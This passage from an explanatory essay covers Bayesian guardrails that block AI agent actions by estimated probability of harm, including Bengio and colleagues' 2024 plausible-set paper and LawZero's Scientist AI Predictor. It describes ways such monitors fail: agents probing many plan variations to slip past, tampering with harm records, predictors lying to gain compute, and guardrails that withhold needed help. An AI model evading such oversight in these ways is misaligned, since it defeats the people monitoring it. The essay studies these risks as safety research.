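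Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 and also found poor calibration. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

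Part of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis, as Epic's relied more on billing records and treatment. The timing of the scores also matters, because ordering tests or antibiotics is a sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In a 2024 study at the same hospital, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before doctors began to act. Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

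The original model was a penalized logistic regression with fixed coefficients, so this was not a failure of Bayesian averaging. Averaging would hardly have helped, though, because 405,000 encounters left little uncertainty about the coefficients for those three health systems. The important uncertainty was whether the same coefficients and definition of sepsis would suit another hospital's patients, and a posterior fitted to the original data does not include that uncertainty.

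### What the alternatives cost

One alternative is to plan for the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones, as in the earlier remedy for out-of-sample disappointment. Statisticians call such a set a credal set and the resulting choice distributionally robust. Simeone also uses these sets to allow for unexpected conditions.

Planning for the worst case makes the system too cautious when the original forecast was right. In the earlier example of 1,000 vessels, 800 had a forecast risk of 0.2% and 200 had a risk of 3%. If the system allows for each risk being one percentage point higher, the worst case for the 800 is 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold, so it stops every vessel. If the forecasts were right, stopping the 800 adds 0.8 per vessel to the expected cost. If the worst case were true, it would save only 0.2 per vessel. The rule with the best worst-case result may also choose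 between actions at random, as Simeone notes, so identical cases can be treated differently.

The size of the set is the hardest choice. When conditions stay the same, the amount of data can determine it, and Simeone reports that sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence are the least cautious that still control disappointment in large samples. The original data do not indicate how large the set should be if conditions change. An allowance of one percentage point would have made no difference to the straight-line forecast, which gave almost no chance to something nearly certain.

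The engineers could also use a wider class of models. If they add a squared term to the straight line, a hundred readings give a forecast of about 140 at a load of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Adding a cubic term too raises the standard deviation to about 8.5, because the readings only weakly constrain how the curve bends beyond the tested loads. If the true relationship were a straight line, a cubic forecast centred on the correct value of 118.3 would still give about an 8% chance of passing 130, and the system would stop unnecessarily. Informative priors on the extra terms make such stops less likely, but the forecast then depends on those priors. Widening the class also helps only if the wider class includes a model close to the truth, which some proposed limits on harm also assume.

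The third option is to monitor the system after deployment and recalibrate or replace it when it fails, as Dawid recommended. This requires observed outcomes, but not a list of the ways the model might be wrong. Suppose a system's predicted risk of harm is 1%, the true risk is 3%, and an alarm goes off after seven harmful events within 300 cases. The alarm would detect the problem about 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% for a system whose forecasts are right. By the end of those cases, an average of nine harmful events would have happened instead of three. For a harm that must not happen even once, monitoring has to rely on milder warning signs.

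Monitoring is also incomplete when the system's actions hide outcomes. If it stops a vessel, nobody learns whether the pressure would have passed 130, so the record shows outcomes only for vessels it judged safe enough to run. In a hospital, an alert can lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Recalibrating on such records without correcting for treatment would lower the forecast risk for patients like those the alerts had helped.

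## How guardrails use predicted probabilities of harm

A guardrail blocks a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm is above a set limit. The rule that stops a pressure vessel when its predicted chance of passing 130 exceeds 1% is a simple example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want a similar check on AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. A Bayesian predictor would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was below the limit.

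The designer has to decide which probability of harm to compare with the guardrail's limit. One option is the posterior predictive probability, which averages over theories of how the world works. This average can be low even when the action is likely to cause harm under a plausible theory.

### A warning with 5% of the weight

Suppose two theories fit the data. One has a posterior weight of 95% and gives a proposed action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The other has a weight of 5% and gives it a 30% chance. The predictive probability of harm is

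0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

so a guardrail with a 2% limit allows the action.

This may be the right decision. If the weights are right, about 1.6% of such actions cause harm, and a designer who wants the lowest expected loss may have chosen the 2% limit for these cases. But if the second theory is true, the action has 15 times the permitted risk. The first harmful outcome would raise that theory's weight from 5% to 94%, and the guardrail would then block the action, which is too late if the harm must not happen even once.

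The decision is also sensitive to the weights, which depend partly on the prior. If the second theory had a weight of 6.4% instead of 5%, the average would reach the limit.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares estimating the probability of harm to consulting a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one unidentified member is right. If their estimates of harm are averaged, the others can outvote the correct member. The highest estimate is never below the true probability.

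Theories are not equally plausible, and a guardrail that blocked an action whenever any theory predicted harm would block everything. The paper therefore gives two rules for choosing which theories the guardrail considers. Both rules assume a finite or countable list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the system might observe and for the harm from each action. The list must include the true theory, with a prior probability above zero.

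The simpler rule applies when observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.095% and 1.5%, so the guardrail uses 30% and blocks the action.

With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other. The chosen theory then has at least as large a product as the true theory and no more weight, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. The proof does not establish how much data is enough, and the rule can fail before that point. If the first theory gave harm a 1.9% chance instead of 0.1%, its product would be larger. The guardrail would then use 1.9% and allow the action, even though the 30% theory might be true.

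An agent's observations are not usually independent, because the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and count a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how cautious the guardrail is. When α is 1, the guardrail uses only the top-ranked theory, and lowering α adds more theories to the set. In the example, the set includes the second theory if α is 0.05 or less. With a higher α, the guardrail uses only the first theory's 0.1% probability of harm, which makes it less cautious than a guardrail that averages over the theories.

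The guarantee is that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. Whenever it is in the set, the guardrail's figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof has two steps:

1. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior weight does not increase on average over time. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability of δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.
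2. That minimum is greater than α. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always qualifies for the set.

Choosing α is difficult in practice. If there are 1,024 theories with equal prior weight and the designer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. Each theory would have far less weight in a list rich enough to describe the real world. Under a prior that halves a theory's weight for each bit in its description, a theory 1,000 bits long would have a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The plausible set could then include almost any theory that the data had not flatly contradicted.

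If the true theory is missing from the list, no value of α gives the guarantee. Every theory on the list could then greatly underestimate the risk, as the straight-line forecast of the vessel's pressure did.

### Four guardrails and an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared both rules with averaging and with a guardrail that uses the true theory, which would not be available in practice. The table shows the results of applying these four guardrails to the earlier example, with its 2% limit.

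| Guardrail | Probability it compares with the limit | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | Average over all theories | 1.6%, allowed |
| Largest product | That of the theory with the largest weight × harm | 30%, blocked |
| Plausible set, α at most 0.05 | Highest in the set | 30%, blocked |
| Plausible set, α above 0.05 | Highest in the set | 0.1%, allowed |
| Cheating | That of the true theory | 0.1% or 30%, depending on which theory is true |

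The test was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten options had a known list of ten zeros and ones. An option's average reward was the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list of the same length had a 1. Individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists counted as a theory, and the agent initially considered them equally probable.

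If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in a "death". The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this threshold to imitate situations where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent favoured options with high expected rewards but sometimes picked others. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked all ten options. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at several limits.

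Under the cheating guardrail, the agent almost never died when the limit was low enough, but it died often when the limit was 10%. This is because the limit applies to each action separately. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping the risk of death over the whole episode to 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

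With the posterior predictive guardrail, there were no deaths at low limits but frequent deaths at higher ones, and reward was generally lower than with the cheating guardrail.

The plausible-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at the higher limits. When α was close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward until the limit reached 10%, when early deaths began to reduce reward more than the risky options increased it. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α, although its assumption of independent observations was false here.

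Neither cautious rule was clearly better than averaging in this test. But the test favored averaging, because the hidden list was drawn from the agent's prior and 1,024 theories are few enough for an exact calculation. These conditions guaranteed that the predictive probabilities were calibrated. A test in which the prior gave too little weight to the dangerous lists would better show whether the cautious rules are worth the lost reward.

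In a separate test with an agent that chose at random, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The overall rate was high because of less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate matters less.

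### A predictor trained without regard to consequences

The bandit has 1,024 theories, but a guardrail for a real agent would need a predictor that can handle almost any question about the world. LawZero, a nonprofit, is trying to build one as the central part of a system called Scientist AI. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this central part, the Predictor, and argues that training is very unlikely to give it harmful goals of its own.

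The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code, along with some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset and a broad prior, such as one that favours theories with short descriptions. The paper calls the Predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and do not depend on their consequences. Such answers can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

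Most text records what people said, which may be false. The training data therefore use one format for claims, with their source and date, and another, factual format for measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the website made the claim. The Predictor must assign probabilities to possible explanations for the claim, including that the Earth really is flat. Users can then ask about the Earth's shape in the factual format and get an estimate of the truth instead of an imitation of what people write.

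The other main requirement is that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might lie now to obtain more computing power or to make the world easier to predict. The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed record of the past. It can still forecast what would happen if someone released one of its answers. This matters for questions like who will win an election, because a trusted forecast might change the result.

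The guardrail uses the same Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm with and without its release. If releasing the answer would raise the odds by more than a set factor, the system withholds it. In the two-theory example, suppose the predictive probability of harm is 0.1% if the agent does nothing. The action raises it to 1.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 16, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling of the odds would block the action.

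This guardrail averages over theories instead of using the most cautious plausible one. Comparing an action with doing nothing makes the guardrail more sensitive to small risks but less sensitive when the risk is already high. For example, it would allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 20% to 30%, because the odds would increase by only 71%.

### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues are concerned with harms that one mistaken answer could not cause. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of many users, and the guardrail has to misjudge a long series of replies for this to happen. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem is

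probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups randomly initialized networks by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

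The proof is that, after training, the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the share across all groups is too. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and the paper offers arguments for this but no measurements. C should be small because the training signal contains nothing about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. R should be small because the harm requires many errors that fit together. Suppose the chatbot has 100 safety-critical exchanges with each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a group would wrongly approve any given reply. If the errors were independent, the share that approved all 10,000 replies would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

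Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors of a neural network are often far from independent. If one in a thousand Predictors in the group had learned to treat flattery as harmless, and therefore approved all the harmful replies, R would be at least one in a thousand. Reward models trained on the same human preferences share errors in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. They propose including many safety questions in training so that such errors raise the loss.

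A simpler argument in the paper does not depend on C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and its guardrail should become as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. But the argument requires the exact guardrail to be safe over a whole deployment. As in the bandit, many individually acceptable risks can add up to a large one, so the designer has to divide a total risk budget among the decisions.

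### What the argument leaves out and how to test it

The argument covers only dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, attempts to rig the prior or the data, agents built on top of the Predictor, and errors caused by too little data or computation. Its measure of harm is the Bayesian posterior, not actual outcomes, so a Predictor can count as safe even if the posterior misses a hazard. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

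For a guardrail, unintended prediction errors matter as much as hidden goals. A Predictor with no goals could still mistakenly give a new kind of cyberattack a 0.1% chance of causing harm because the data contained nothing like it. The cautious rules in the 2024 paper address this danger more directly, although they too require a list of theories that includes the true one.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests:

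- To check whether the Predictor distinguishes facts from claims, researchers can ask about the same claim in both formats. They can also reword or translate questions and see whether the answers stay consistent.
- To check R, they can train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.
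- To check C, they can test whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients, helps to identify the dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. If it does, training could favour them by accident.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two further experiments. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would retrain an existing large model with the new method and check whether deception decreases as training continues. He said any loss of ability is hard to measure because most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

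In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still being built. Late that month, LawZero's *Research* page listed no test of the Predictor, but it also omitted the July paper, so the lack of a listed test is only weak evidence that LawZero had no results.

### Objections and replies

Exact Bayesian calculations are impossible for theories this rich. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes training neural networks to estimate the posterior, much as prior-fitted networks do for tabular data, and using similar methods to search for cautious theories. It also suggests working with partial theories, like people's accounts of what could go wrong. These are research directions, and the paper acknowledges that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The 2026 paper proposes leaving a safety margin and withholding answers when the approximation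 may be poor, but this approach works only if the system can detect when that is the case.

A guardrail can also be too cautious. A theory may agree with a harmless one about everything observed so far but predict disaster the first time an agent uses a certain tool. As long as the guardrail blocks the tool, no observation can separate the two theories, and their relative weights stay as they were in the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could provide the missing observations by demonstrating harmless behaviour, but they list the problem as unsolved. The 2026 paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false if someone needs urgent medical advice.

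Critics also ask how anyone could define harm precisely enough. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach does not need a mathematical definition, which he considers essentially impossible where people and society are involved. Designers would describe the harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor would assign a probability to each possible interpretation. If an action is harmful under an interpretation with a 5% probability, that interpretation can add as much as five percentage points to the predicted risk, enough to exceed a 2% limit. An interpretation with a 1% probability would not be enough by itself, so averaging can hide a minority interpretation just as it hides a minority theory.

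The description also has to distinguish harm from recorded harm. The two are identical while the records are accurate, so data collected during that time cannot separate them. If an agent tampered with the records, the new data would favour the theory that only recorded harm counts. According to the 2024 paper, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

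The most serious objection is that an agent could search for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates, as optimizers do with surrogate models. If a guardrail wrongly approves only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that can try 10,000 independent variations of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio agreed in the interview that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He proposed that the Predictor estimate its own reliability and reject questions it can't answer well, and that developers train the agent and the guardrail together so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak areas.

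The second defence is unavailable for the first planned use, which puts the guardrail around agents that other companies have already trained. Those agents may have learned from the guardrail's past rejections, and some may be more capable than the Predictor. Limiting how often an agent can retry after a rejection would help, but the guardrail would still need testing against agents that are trying to get past it.

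Finally, the work may come too late. Companies are already building powerful agents, and Bengio estimates that training a full-size Predictor from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio proposes producing something useful at every stage. An early version would retrain an existing model and add it to companies' existing monitors, which would reduce some risks while work on the full system continued. He accepts that this version would lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch, but thinks it would probably still be safe enough. Without that guarantee, the case for using it would depend on how well it catches harmful actions compared with existing monitors.
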